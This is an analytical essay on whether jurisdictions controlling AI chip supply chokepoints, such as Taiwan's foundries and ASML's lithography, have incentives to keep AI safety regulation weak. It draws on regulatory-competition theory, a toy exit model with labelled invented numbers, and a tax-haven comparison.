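# Do States That Control AI Chokepoints Have Reasons Not to Regulate AI Safety?

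## What is a chokepoint jurisdiction, and why might it keep AI rules loose?

Developers train and run the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. These chips and data centres are called frontier compute. A few companies in a few countries make the chips and the machines, materials and memory needed to produce them. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot quickly replace. A chokepoint jurisdiction is a state or territory whose law governs such a step in the supply of frontier compute. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are supplier states, which export chips, memory or chip-making equipment. Host states have large AI data centres in their territory, often for foreign developers.

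Many governments are also deciding how strictly to regulate AI. An AI safety rule here means a legal duty meant to reduce serious harm from AI, such as testing, incident reporting or security requirements. Chokepoint jurisdictions arguably have a reason to keep such rules weak. Some of them rely on a stronger state for their defence, and that state cares about them partly because of what they make. If strict rules drove customers away, that state might lose interest in defending them. Whether this argument is right depends a good deal on who makes what and whom a given law binds.

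### From lithography machine to data centre

Making an AI accelerator, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training a model, begins with a machine from the Dutch company ASML. ASML is the only company that builds equipment that prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet light. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, puts ASML's share of this step at 100 percent. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) described customers eager to place orders as far ahead as 2030, with demand likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. In September, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026* (Shilov, 2026) reported the company's statement that it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe that year.

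The machine prints patterns onto silicon wafers, the discs on which chips are made, and Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are major wafer makers. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu are important in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, and Tokyo Electron is a leading supplier of other factory tools. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces an accelerator's production through all of these firms. Japan has 26 percent of the market for chip-making equipment and 12 percent of the market for materials, according to the trade publication Evertiq (2025). *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites a warning from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, that overall shares can understate dependence on a particular input that is hard to replace.

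Chip designs usually come from the United States. Evertiq credits US firms with 51 percent of chip design worldwide and 68 percent of design software and licensed circuit designs combined. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, from ETO, a research group that maps the chip supply chain, puts the US share of design software alone at 96 percent, though its data are from about 2021. Nvidia leads in accelerators, where Akimitsu puts the top firm's share at about 86 percent.

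Nvidia owns no factory that could make these chips, so TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes them. TSMC held a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung held 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent that quarter, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include both older and newer chips. Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips is even higher. Akimitsu gives 92 percent, but that number comes from a 2021 source. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) puts the share at "about 90 percent", which is the safer figure to use.

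An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit right beside the processor. South Korean firms lead this step. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50 percent of revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to rounded figures in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Using Korean export statistics, the investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter revenue of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (Kwon, 2026). Korean law covers both companies, so it hardly matters to the Korean state which one leads.

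TSMC then joins memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging, where Akimitsu puts its market share at about 90 percent. Foxconn, another Taiwanese company, assembles many of the servers. The finished machines go to data centres, where the market is less concentrated. The three largest cloud companies, all American, together hold 63 percent of it.

Akimitsu measures concentration at all of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of each supplier's market share and multiplies the total by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. AI models, at about 1,150, are as concentrated as a market of nearly nine equal firms, and cloud computing, at 1,410, as a market of seven. High-bandwidth memory, at 4,174, is equivalent to between two and three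 firms, advanced packaging to barely more than one, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography to exactly one.

No state controls the whole supply chain, though. TSMC cannot print chips without ASML's machines, Nvidia cannot sell chips without TSMC to make them, and ASML buys specialised parts from abroad. A factory can also be subject to the laws of countries other than the one it stands in. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States extends its export controls to foreign goods made with US technology. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* concludes that a December 2024 version of the rule treated effectively every chip in the world as American in origin, at least for the purpose of controlling chip-making equipment that contains chips.

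### The silicon shield

Akimitsu traces the idea that dependence between trading partners can become political power to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can draw smaller partners into trade and then exploit their reliance on it. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how a state with jurisdiction over the hub of a global network can cut its adversaries off. China did something similar with gallium, a metal used in chips. China produces about 99 percent of the world's supply, and it required export licences from 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

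Taiwan uses the world's dependence on its chips to gain protection. The idea that this dependence makes Taiwan safer is called the silicon shield. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase in a 2001 book of that name, which presented the island's electronics industry as a protection against Chinese attack. The reasoning is that China, which claims Taiwan as its own, would damage its own chip supply by attacking, and that the United States would have a strong reason to intervene. The Stimson Center stresses the American interest.

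Taiwanese officials draw the connection themselves. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore, calls the resilience of the chip supply "inseparable" from peace in the Taiwan Strait and notes that the island keeps more than 90 percent of its most advanced capacity at home. This is advocacy, so it is weak evidence on whether the shield would hold. But it is decent evidence that people in the Taiwanese government think in these terms, and a government's beliefs would shape its AI laws.

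The doubts about Taiwan's chip shield are serious, because a protector that needs a faraway island's chips has a motive both to defend the island and to build factories at home. The United States is acting on both. It is Taiwan's most important backer and arms supplier, yet it presses Taiwanese firms to move production, and TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona, as AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reported. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a Taipei trade show that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability", according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026). The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 percent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. That looks ambitious, since one of TSMC's six planned Arizona plants was running when the Stimson Center wrote in May 2026.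 But the push to move production has already weakened Taiwanese people's trust in the United States, and with it their confidence in the shield.

Taiwan's geography also weakens the shield, which works only while chips can leave the island. A conflict in the Strait could stop them. Taiwan's factories also depend on imports that its government does not control, including Dutch machines, Chinese gallium and germanium, and helium. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before the war in Iran halted its output. China has not invaded, but military risk could explain that just as well as the chips, and nobody can test what China would have done without them.

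Among the supplier states, Taiwan is the only clear case of one that relies for its security on other countries' need for what it supplies. It has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. South Korea and Japan do, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO; all three commitments are decades older than the AI boom. It is hard to imagine Washington ending its alliance with Seoul because Micron had caught up in memory. What these states mainly get from their chokepoints is money and attention from Washington. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company's revenue passed 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 80 percent. The United States and China also hold chokepoints, but the security argument does not apply to them because neither relies on a protector.

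### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the hypothesis is a chain:

1. The state's security depends on other countries needing what it supplies.
2. The customers dislike AI safety rules.
3. The customers can go elsewhere, a move that economists call exit.
4. The government therefore holds back from strict rules.

The argument works only if all four of its steps are true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true would then be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, so the argument would more likely be wrong than right even though each step is plausible.

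The argument assumes that a supplier state depends on other countries needing what it supplies, which is plausible for Taiwan but weak for the other supplier states. Even without this assumption, a government might go easy on AI to protect export earnings and tax revenue. That would be ordinary regulatory competition, in which states adjust their rules to attract or keep mobile firms, money or assets. If each state loosened its rules because the others had, the result would be a race to the bottom. But a government that stands to lose revenue has less at stake than one that fears for its survival, so this commercial incentive to keep rules loose should be weaker.

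Customers probably dislike rules that cost them money or delay a product, but many safety rules do not affect them. Some buyers may even want a well-regulated supplier. President Lai Ching-te told the same Taipei trade show that Taiwan's chip industry rests on democracy and the rule of law. The Taipei Times report presents this as part of an effort to promote the island as a reliable source. Lai was not talking about AI safety rules, so his remark shows only that a government can market its legal system as an advantage.

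The threat of exit looks like the weakest part of the argument at present. A chipmaker that dislikes Dutch law has no other supplier of extreme-ultraviolet machines. TSMC's nearest competitor has less than a tenth of its market share. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, and Hsiao describes a business limited by supply. In late 2026, buyers are competing for that supply. This could change over five or ten years, because customers and governments can pay for new factories, as they have in Arizona. But the pressure to build in Arizona comes from Washington. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has said that tariffs are coming for companies that do not make chips in the United States. AsiaOne quoted an executive of the Taiwanese packaging firm ASE as saying of production abroad, "I don't think we have a choice". Chip production can leave Taiwan, but nobody in these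 accounts is moving it to avoid an AI safety rule.

The last link, from fear of exit to weak law, is the hardest to check. Loose AI rules alone don't show that a state fears exit, because it may have them for other reasons: its own companies lobbied for them, it has few AI developers, or its legislators have other priorities. Better evidence would be ministers or legislators who softened a rule and said they did so to avoid losing chip customers. The hypothesis could be correct even if the fear has no basis in the market, since a government could still hold back because of it.

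### Three kinds of rule

A chokepoint jurisdiction can write at least three kinds of AI rules, and they bind different people. Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating them as one thing.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Example of a duty | Does it reach a US developer that only buys Taiwanese-made chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on AI developers and users in the territory | Firms and public bodies that build, sell or use AI there | Test a diagnostic system before hospitals use it | No |
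| Supply conditions on exports | The exporter directly; the buyer through the licence or contract | Ship only to buyers that report serious incidents | Yes, if Taiwan imposes them |
| Rules on data centres in the territory | The operator directly; its tenants through their contracts | Identify customers and report very large training runs | Only if it also rents computing there |

Suppose a US company trains a model in Texas on Nvidia accelerators, whose chips TSMC makes in Taiwan. Under a hypothetical strict Taiwanese law, anyone who deploys a high-risk AI system on the island would have to test it first and report any serious accident. A hospital in Taipei that uses AI to read scans would have to comply, and so would TSMC if it used such a system to run its plants. The Texas company would not have to do anything, because it deploys nothing in Taiwan and buying a chip does not count as using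 AI there. Its chips would arrive at the same price and on the same date, with no new paperwork.

If the company also offers a chatbot to people in Taiwan, the statute could bind it as a seller of AI services. If it finds the duties too heavy, it can withdraw the chatbot and keep buying chips. Taiwanese users would lose a product, but TSMC would lose nothing. For this kind of law, the chain of reasoning fails at an early step, because the customers that matter for the silicon shield have no reason to object.

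The same example shows a limit of such laws as safety policy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that rules on deployment alone cannot prevent the worst risks. A copy of a trained model runs on comparatively little computing power, so regulators will struggle to find every copy, and thieves can use a stolen copy where no regulator can reach. The paper therefore argues for rules on development as well. Most frontier models are developed far from Taiwan, and a Taiwanese statute on AI use would not regulate that development.

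Supply conditions attach to the sale itself, so the buyer in Texas would have to meet them, and the fear of exit makes more sense. Supplier states have some power to control exports on their own authority. The Netherlands cited public-security powers in an EU regulation when it required licences for more chip-making machines in 2023, and Japan used a 1949 trade law to cover 23 types of equipment, CSIS reports. These controls are based on the type of item. Allied countries' controls based on the buyer's use of it are much narrower, and apply almost only to weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with a possible exception for the EU. A condition such as "test your models before release" concerns the buyer's conduct, so most supplier states would probably have to pass new legislation to impose it.

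A state can regulate AI developers through the data centres it hosts. Most AI development takes place on rented chips accessed over a network, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so the state can require data centre operators to check who their customers are and to report very large training runs. The United States ordered a version of this for foreign cloud customers in October 2023, in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A foreign developer that rents computing in a host state would come under such a rule even if it had no office or customers there. But it could look for a data centre in another country, which is much easier than finding an alternative to TSMC.

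## When would a safety rule make customers leave?

A developer that rents computing power can leave a data centre more easily than a chip designer can leave TSMC, but both would have to pay to move. The more it costs them to move, the stricter a government can be before it loses customers. Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem for decades, mostly for taxes and pollution limits, and they disagree about whether competition for firms that can move weakens rules at all.

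### Sorting, racing and trading up

The optimistic view goes back to Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Tiebout wanted to know how a government could learn which public services people want, since people have a reason to understate their wishes to avoid the tax. Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want by moving to the town whose schools, beaches and taxes suit them, much as shoppers do by what they buy. Competition between towns then serves the people who live in them.

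Tiebout's argument needs strong assumptions. Among other things, people must move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and need no local job, and one town's services must not affect its neighbours. Tiebout relaxed some of these assumptions. If lifeguards across the country won higher wages, taxes in beach towns would rise, and a resident who cared little for the beach would compare the extra tax with the cost of moving. A chip customer facing a new rule makes the same comparison. But a chipmaker that needs extreme-ultraviolet machines has only one supplier, whereas Tiebout assumed many towns. An AI safety rule in one country can also protect people in others. Tiebout thought that where such spillovers are large, a wider authority might have to take over.

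The pessimistic view is the race to the bottom, which Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, describes as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off. Suppose, with invented scores, that two states get 3 points each if both keep strict rules and 2 each if both loosen them. If only one loosens, it takes the other's factories and gets 4, while the other gets 1. Each state scores higher by loosening, whatever the other does, so both loosen and get 2 points each instead of 3.

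Revesz argues against the idea of a race. In his view, a state in effect sells firms the right to locate there, and competition between sellers is normally good. His main support is a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab. In the model, capital moves freely, workers stay put, and more capital means higher wages. Each state chooses a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Competition pushes the tax down to the cost of the services that the capital uses. The state then tightens its pollution limit until slightly cleaner air would cost residents more in wages than they would pay for it. This is the right amount of regulation, so no race occurs. But the result depends on the tax matching the cost of services. If a state taxes capital more heavily to raise revenue, it will set its pollution limit too loosely to attract more capital to tax. If it undercharges capital to win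 a prestigious factory, it will set the limit too strictly. The model also leaves out pollution that crosses borders.

Revesz mentions another case that fits chokepoints better than the race does. A state may set rules that are too strict if capital cannot move and some of a firm's shareholders live elsewhere, because its residents enjoy the benefits while outsiders bear part of the cost. A government is in roughly that position if it hosts an irreplaceable factory whose customers are mostly foreign.

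Laxer rules are also not always worse. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, separates whether rules become laxer from whether they become worse, and blames much of the usual confusion on the word "bottom". For example, a race to laxity might improve a state's rules by making it drop a useless paperwork duty. Swire nevertheless expects many environmental races to end badly, because officials cannot measure a rule's benefits well, some of those benefits go to other states, and organised industries have more influence than the public. These failures can all happen without a firm threatening to leave, so a weak AI law in a chokepoint state does not by itself show that the state feared losing customers.

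Competition can also make rules stricter, which the political scientist David Vogel called "trading up", or the California effect. Vogel and Kagan (2002) explain in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that exporters must meet the strict standards of a large, rich market, and once they have paid to do so, they often want the same standards at home, where the rules will burden competitors that have not yet adapted. The effect is most likely when the strict market is large and a main export destination, when compliance costs little compared with the value of access to that market, and when the rule concerns the product itself. It is much weaker for rules about how the product is made, because steel looks the same whether or not the furnace was clean.

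Developers can escape a production rule, such as a limit on how they train models inside a particular country's data centres, by moving the training elsewhere. Moving does not exempt them from a product rule, such as a duty to test a chatbot before selling it in the European Union. Taiwan and the Netherlands get their leverage from what they sell. They are small markets for AI services, so they have little chance of setting a world standard through their own consumers.

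### What a valued location can charge

Firms pay more to be in some places than in others. *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization* (Baldwin and Krugman, 2002) models this with a northern region where all industry has gathered and a southern region with none. Firms in the north gain from being near one another and near their customers. This gain is called an agglomeration rent, and the north can tax part of it without losing any firms.

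A firm stays in the north as long as (1 − t) × Ω is at least 1 − t*. Here t is the northern tax rate, t* is the southern one, and Ω is the ratio of the firm's real pre-tax reward in the north to its reward if it alone moved south. In a made-up example where Ω is 1.25 and the southern tax is 10 percent, the north can charge up to 28 percent without losing the firm, since 0.72 × 1.25 = 0.9.

In the full model, the north sets its tax first, then the south sets its own, and then firms choose where to locate. The north keeps its rate just low enough that the south would rather not cut its own tax to capture the industry. Baldwin and Krugman compare this to a monopolist that holds its price low enough to keep a rival out of the market. Each firm's reason to stay depends on the others, so if the north sets its tax too high, the whole cluster can leave at once and may never come back. A cautious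 government would therefore set its tax somewhat below the highest rate that would keep the industry.

European tax data loosely fit this picture. Baldwin and Krugman compared corporate tax revenue as a share of GDP from 1965 to 2000 in a rich core (Germany, Benelux, France and Italy) and four poorer countries (Greece, Portugal, Spain and Ireland). The core's share stayed between 7 and 10 percent while Europe's economies grew closer together. The gap between the groups widened until the mid-1980s and then narrowed, mostly because the poorer countries' share rose. They admit that this measure is crude. On a better measure, which covers 16 countries from 1982, effective tax rates rose until the late 1980s and then fell. So the data count against a simple race over those decades, but they don't show that agglomeration rents prevented one.

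A safety rule, much like a tax, adds to what customers spend to do business in a place. Taiwan's cluster of foundries, packaging plants and server makers probably lets its government add a good deal to those costs without driving customers away. But a government keeps the tax revenue it collects, while much of the benefit of an AI safety rule may go abroad. A state that can add only so much to its customers' costs might therefore prefer to do so through taxes.

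### How far firms moved to escape pollution rules

Polluting factories mostly did not crowd into countries with lax environmental rules, which economists call pollution havens, as they would have if strict rules easily drove firms away. Vogel and Kagan review studies from the 1990s of American states and of countries, and report that environmental rules had little effect on where firms located and that places with strict rules had no more trouble attracting investment than places with lax ones. The most likely explanation is that compliance cost little compared with the other expenses of running a factory. The World Bank economist David Wheeler also found that air quality had improved in major cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States as capital became more mobile, whereas a race to the bottom in regulation would have made it worse.

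There are exceptions. Some studies found rapid growth of foreign investment in dirty industries in poorer countries, although a study of American firms found that their dirty investment grew faster in rich countries with stricter rules. Braithwaite and Drahos (1999), in *Ratcheting Up and Driving Down Global Regulatory Standards*, note that a good deal of asbestos manufacturing moved to developing countries in the 1970s. After interviewing 500 people involved in making global business rules, they concluded that safety and environmental standards had risen more often than fallen, while most economic regulation outside financial security and intellectual property had loosened.

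This evidence is old and concerns costs that were small to begin with, so it doesn't show what firms would do about a rule that doubled the price of training a model. The political scientists Debora Spar and David Yoffie offer a better guide to such cases. In their account, which Vogel and Kagan summarise, races are most likely when products or key inputs are much the same everywhere, when costs differ a lot between countries, and when a firm loses little by moving to a new site. Advanced chip production doesn't meet at least the last of these conditions, though renting computing by the hour might meet all three.

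Officials may also refuse stricter rules because they fear losing business, even if no firm has moved and the fear is wrong. Vogel and Kagan call this a "political drag effect." Studies of factory locations would miss it, because they record only where firms went and not which laws officials never proposed. This gap in the evidence is serious for chokepoint states, because the argument concerns their fear of losing business.

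### A model with invented numbers

A customer that uses a site in a chokepoint state faces a new rule. Let *c* be the yearly cost of complying and *a* the site's yearly advantage over the best alternative, such as cheaper power or better yields. Let *F* be the one-off cost of moving and *r* the discount rate, which turns that one-off cost into a yearly one. The customer leaves if

*c* > *a* + *rF*.

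Suppose *a* is $200 million, *F* is $3 billion and *r* is 10 percent. (The dollar figures and probabilities in this example are invented.) Moving costs the equivalent of $300 million a year, so the threshold is $500 million. A rule that costs the customer $400 million a year would be very unpopular, but the customer would stay.

The formula assumes that the rule is permanent. If a customer expects it to last only five years, the customer has less time to recover the cost of moving, and the threshold rises to about $990 million. The threshold depends even more on whether the site already exists. A company choosing where to put a new data centre has to build it somewhere, so *F* is close to zero and the threshold falls to $200 million. A state can therefore lose new data centres even if no existing site moves.

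On these numbers, a rule that costs customers a total of $100 million a year should not make any of them leave, since even a single customer bearing the whole cost would stay. But the government may still reject it. Suppose the rule brings the state benefits of $50 million a year after its own costs, but adds a 1 percent chance each year that customers will jointly fund a rival supplier abroad, a loss the state values at $20 billion. The expected loss is 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million a year, which would leave the state $150 million a year worse off. It would accept the rule only if it thought the added chance was below 0.25 percent.

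If the other states that could host a rival supplier adopt the same rule, customers gain little by paying for a factory there, because it would face the same duties. If the added chance then falls to 0.1 percent, the expected loss drops to $20 million and the state comes out $30 million ahead.

The answer also changes if someone counts the benefits to other countries. If these are $400 million a year, subtracting the $100 million that customers pay leaves $300 million.

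| Who adopts the rule, and who counts | Benefit to the state | Benefit abroad | Customers' cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state; only its own interests | 50 | not counted | not counted | 200 | −150 |
| Rivals too; only the state's own interests | 50 | not counted | not counted | 20 | +30 |
| One state; everyone's interests | 50 | 400 | 100 | 200 | +150 |
| Rivals too; everyone's interests | 50 | 400 | 100 | 20 | +330 |

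*Invented figures, in millions of dollars a year. Each total covers the rule in one state.*

So a rule can be good for the world and still be bad for the state that would have to pass it. The worldwide totals are, if anything, too low, because some of the state's losses to a rival supplier would be gains for the rival's country. There is also room for a deal, because the state needs a little more than $150 million a year to agree, and people abroad gain $300 million even after subtracting customers' costs. Other governments could offer the state money, market access or security guarantees.

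A joint rule would be cheaper than paying one state to act alone, but it requires trust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five things that help competing AI companies cooperate on safety: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company that shows restraint when the others don't, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everybody cheats. Much of this also applies to governments. In the example, a state that adopts the rule while its rivals back out loses $150 million a year, so it will want them to commit first or at the same time.

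Small groups of governments can agree on a common rule more easily. Vogel and Kagan cite work by Philipp Genschel and Thomas Plümper on why governments agreed on capital standards for banks but European governments failed to agree on a common tax on interest payments. A few countries could benefit from the banking standards by themselves, and the benefits grew as others joined, whereas the tax needed many countries from the start. Chokepoints look more like banking, since most steps in chip production would need agreement among two to four governments.

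### Where the one percent comes from

The state's decision depends on how much the rule raises the chance of a rival supplier, and 1 percent looks too high for a cheap rule. At a 10 percent discount rate, a rule that costs customers $100 million a year forever costs them $1 billion in today's money. A rival to TSMC would cost tens of billions at the very least, so it would make no sense for customers to build one to save $1 billion.

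Customers might build an alternative supply if a safety rule made them doubt their future access. A customer that sees a government stop shipments over a missing safety report will wonder what else could lead it to stop them, and a halt in supply costs far more than a report. The added chance that customers build an alternative should therefore depend on the kind of rule. If Taiwan required its hospitals to test diagnostic software, Nvidia would learn almost nothing about its chip supply, so an added chance near zero seems right. Nvidia would learn much more if a minister gained the power to suspend exports to careless AI developers, and an added chance of 1 percent is at least conceivable in that case.

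The silicon shield could make the loss much larger. If the Taiwanese government believed that a rival supplier would deprive the island of that protection, it might put the loss at $1 trillion instead of $20 billion. It would then refuse a rule worth $50 million a year if the rule added more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of that outcome. This is the most persuasive form of the chokepoint argument because it explains how a government could rationally reject a law that looks harmless.

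But the same reasoning would rule out almost everything else a government does. A new labour law, a higher electricity price or a corporate tax rise could each add a 1 in 20,000 chance of driving customers away, and nobody can estimate chances that small. A reputation for careful regulation might also make customers slightly more willing to stay. A government that cites this risk to block AI safety rules while passing costlier laws of other kinds probably has another reason for blocking them.

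### Losing sales when nobody moves

A rule can also hurt a supplier state by reducing the total demand for chips, even if no customer moves to a rival. Suppose the main AI markets agree to make developers pause large training runs until they pass a safety test, and developers buy 3 percent fewer accelerators as a result. A supplier state whose firms sell $100 billion of AI chips a year would lose $3 billion in sales. If half of that were profit, the loss would be $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the expected loss from exit in the example above.

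A state that fears its customers will leave for rivals should want those rivals to adopt the same rule, but a state that fears lower overall demand should want nobody to adopt it. The second state would find an international agreement the worst outcome. It would still have little reason to keep its domestic AI law weak, because a law that covers only AI use in Taiwan or the Netherlands barely changes how many chips the world buys.

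How much demand would fall depends on the rule. Incident reporting would hardly affect chip purchases, while a cap on the size of training runs could reduce them a lot. Rules that cause delays mostly postpone sales, and when buyers are already queueing for chips, as they were in late 2026, a small fall in demand may only shorten the queue. Some safety rules would increase demand, since testing a model also takes computing power. Suppliers also have reason to worry about accidents, which can lead to stricter rules, so a chipmaker that thought ahead might prefer a moderate rule now to a severe one later. Braithwaite and Drahos found dozens of cases in which rules became stricter after a disaster, as drug regulation did after thalidomide.

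### Regulatory arbitrage in AI

Writers on AI policy usually discuss exit as regulatory arbitrage, which means exploiting differences between countries' rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2024), in *AI Regulation*, treat it as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies may then withdraw from the market. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible international outcomes: many local regimes that tolerate some evasion, harmonised rules, one powerful jurisdiction setting the standard for everyone, or a world split into separate regimes.

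They improve on the model above by including evasion as a third choice, besides complying and leaving. If a company can evade a rule for $60 million when complying would cost $100 million, it will neither comply nor leave. A state could then have a strict law that drives no customers away and adds no safety. So the fact that customers stayed is poor evidence that a rule was both tolerable and effective.

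In most of the paper's examples, though, companies that leave give up sales to consumers, not an input they need. Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple delayed or held back AI products in Europe. Like the chatbot's withdrawal from Taiwan, these exits do not threaten the silicon shield. The paper also describes the Trump administration's January 2025 order loosening federal AI policy as a possible invitation for companies to move operations to the United States. In the model, moving makes sense only if the savings on compliance exceed *a* + *rF*. Savings that large are plausible for a new data centre but hard to believe for a chip plant.

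Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and cooperate only where they benefit. If they are right, other governments will fund rival chip factories regardless of Taiwan's AI law. Taiwan's advantage would shrink, but a safety rule would add only a small part of the total risk to that advantage, and lawmakers should count only that part when they consider the rule.

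Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri rejects all three assumptions that this belief depends on: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than giving up the rules takes away.

The objection that AI leads are short-lived does not apply to chokepoints. Abiri's evidence for it is that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, on a ranking based on users' votes, shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But leads in chip production last much longer, and ASML's monopoly gives the Netherlands a lasting lead to protect.

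Abiri has a better case on the cost of rules, but overstates it. The British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, cut the time to authorise a firm by 40 percent. Firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they were probably stronger to begin with. Abiri also reports that a Chinese safety review delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, and that the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs. These cases suggest that the cost of compliance depends on how lawmakers write the rule. Even if *c* is low, a chokepoint state may still hesitate to regulate because it is worried about a rival supplier rather than its customers' bills.

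Abiri also quotes companies' warnings about relocation. OpenAI has warned of regulatory arbitrage. Anthropic told the US government that American developers might have to move overseas, but it cited a shortage of energy. That fits the model, since a site without enough power has lost most of its advantage, whatever its safety law requires. Such statements are easy to make and come from companies with an interest in the outcome, so they are weak evidence about who would really move.

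Abiri concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play." That may well be right for all countries together, but it is bad advice for a single state in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player that holds back alone gets the lowest score. Abiri would reply that there is no dilemma, because a country gains nothing from deregulating even when it acts alone. Whether that holds for a chokepoint state depends on the likelihood and size of the loss it fears, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* provides little information about either.

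### Predictions to check

The model and the theories behind it lead to predictions that the record can support or contradict:

1. Customers leave quickly when moving means filing papers and slowly when it means building factories. Tax havens and ship registries should therefore show much more exit than chip production.
2. Strict rules survive when customers cannot escape them by moving, for example because a large market or a port applies them to everyone who enters.
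3. A state that fears exit asks its rivals to act too, and becomes more willing once they do. A state that fears lower demand for chips resists joint rules as well.
4. Supplier states object more to supply conditions than to rules on AI use at home. If they keep even their domestic rules weak, fear of losing chip customers is a poor explanation.
5. Host states competing for data centres that nobody has built yet offer looser terms than supplier states do.
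6. If security matters more than money, Taiwan is more cautious about AI rules than South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have formal defence commitments from the United States.

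## What happened when tax and financial havens were pressed to raise standards?

Tax havens are a good test of the prediction that customers leave quickly when moving takes only paperwork. A depositor can transfer money from Jersey to Hong Kong in a day, and a company can change its legal home without moving any employees. If fear of losing customers stops any government from raising standards, it should stop the governments of tax havens.

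### Making a living from law

Palan's *History of tax havens* describes modern havens as states that use their lawmaking power to attract foreign clients. The technique began in New Jersey in the 1880s. The state needed money, and a New York corporate lawyer named Dill persuaded the governor to offer companies easy terms of incorporation and to tax those that made New Jersey their headquarters. Delaware set out to copy this in 1898. New Jersey tightened its company law in 1913, and much of the business moved to Delaware, where it remains. Poor Swiss cantons such as Zug took up the idea in the 1920s, and in 1934 Switzerland began protecting bank secrecy under criminal law. The Cayman Islands passed a full set of haven laws in 1966. By 2008 they were the world's fourth-largest financial centre.

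Some states earn money from things only a state can do, which scholars call the commercialisation of sovereignty. Slemrod (2008), in *Why Is Elvis on Burkina Faso Postage Stamps?*, compares three examples of this, which are stamps made for foreign collectors, tax havens and money laundering. Anyone can print a picture of Elvis, but collectors will pay for it as a stamp only if a country issues it. Slemrod found that small countries, and countries that find it hard to raise revenue in other ways, are more likely to sell such stamps and to become tax havens.

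Small states have an advantage as havens because a haven's earnings don't depend on its size, while the tax revenue it gives up does. An island of 50,000 people that stops taxing company profits loses little, because it has few companies of its own, whereas France would lose far more. *The Market for Tax Havens* (Laffitte, 2024) reports that registering a trust in the Cayman Islands costs $500, plus $500 a year to maintain it. Each fee is small, but the offshore sector brought in 33 percent of the islands' tax revenue in 2020.

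Laffitte dated the legal reforms of 48 havens and estimated that their income per person grew 3.4 percentage points a year faster over ten years than in comparable countries that did not become havens. Laffitte also found that when British colonies became independent, many became havens, and existing havens responded by updating their own laws, often adopting the same legal devices as their neighbours. Some Pacific havens copied other countries' statutes. Palan quotes the political scientist Jason Sharman as saying that competition among them often produced "only the thinnest of margins."

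### Why havens tend to have good governments

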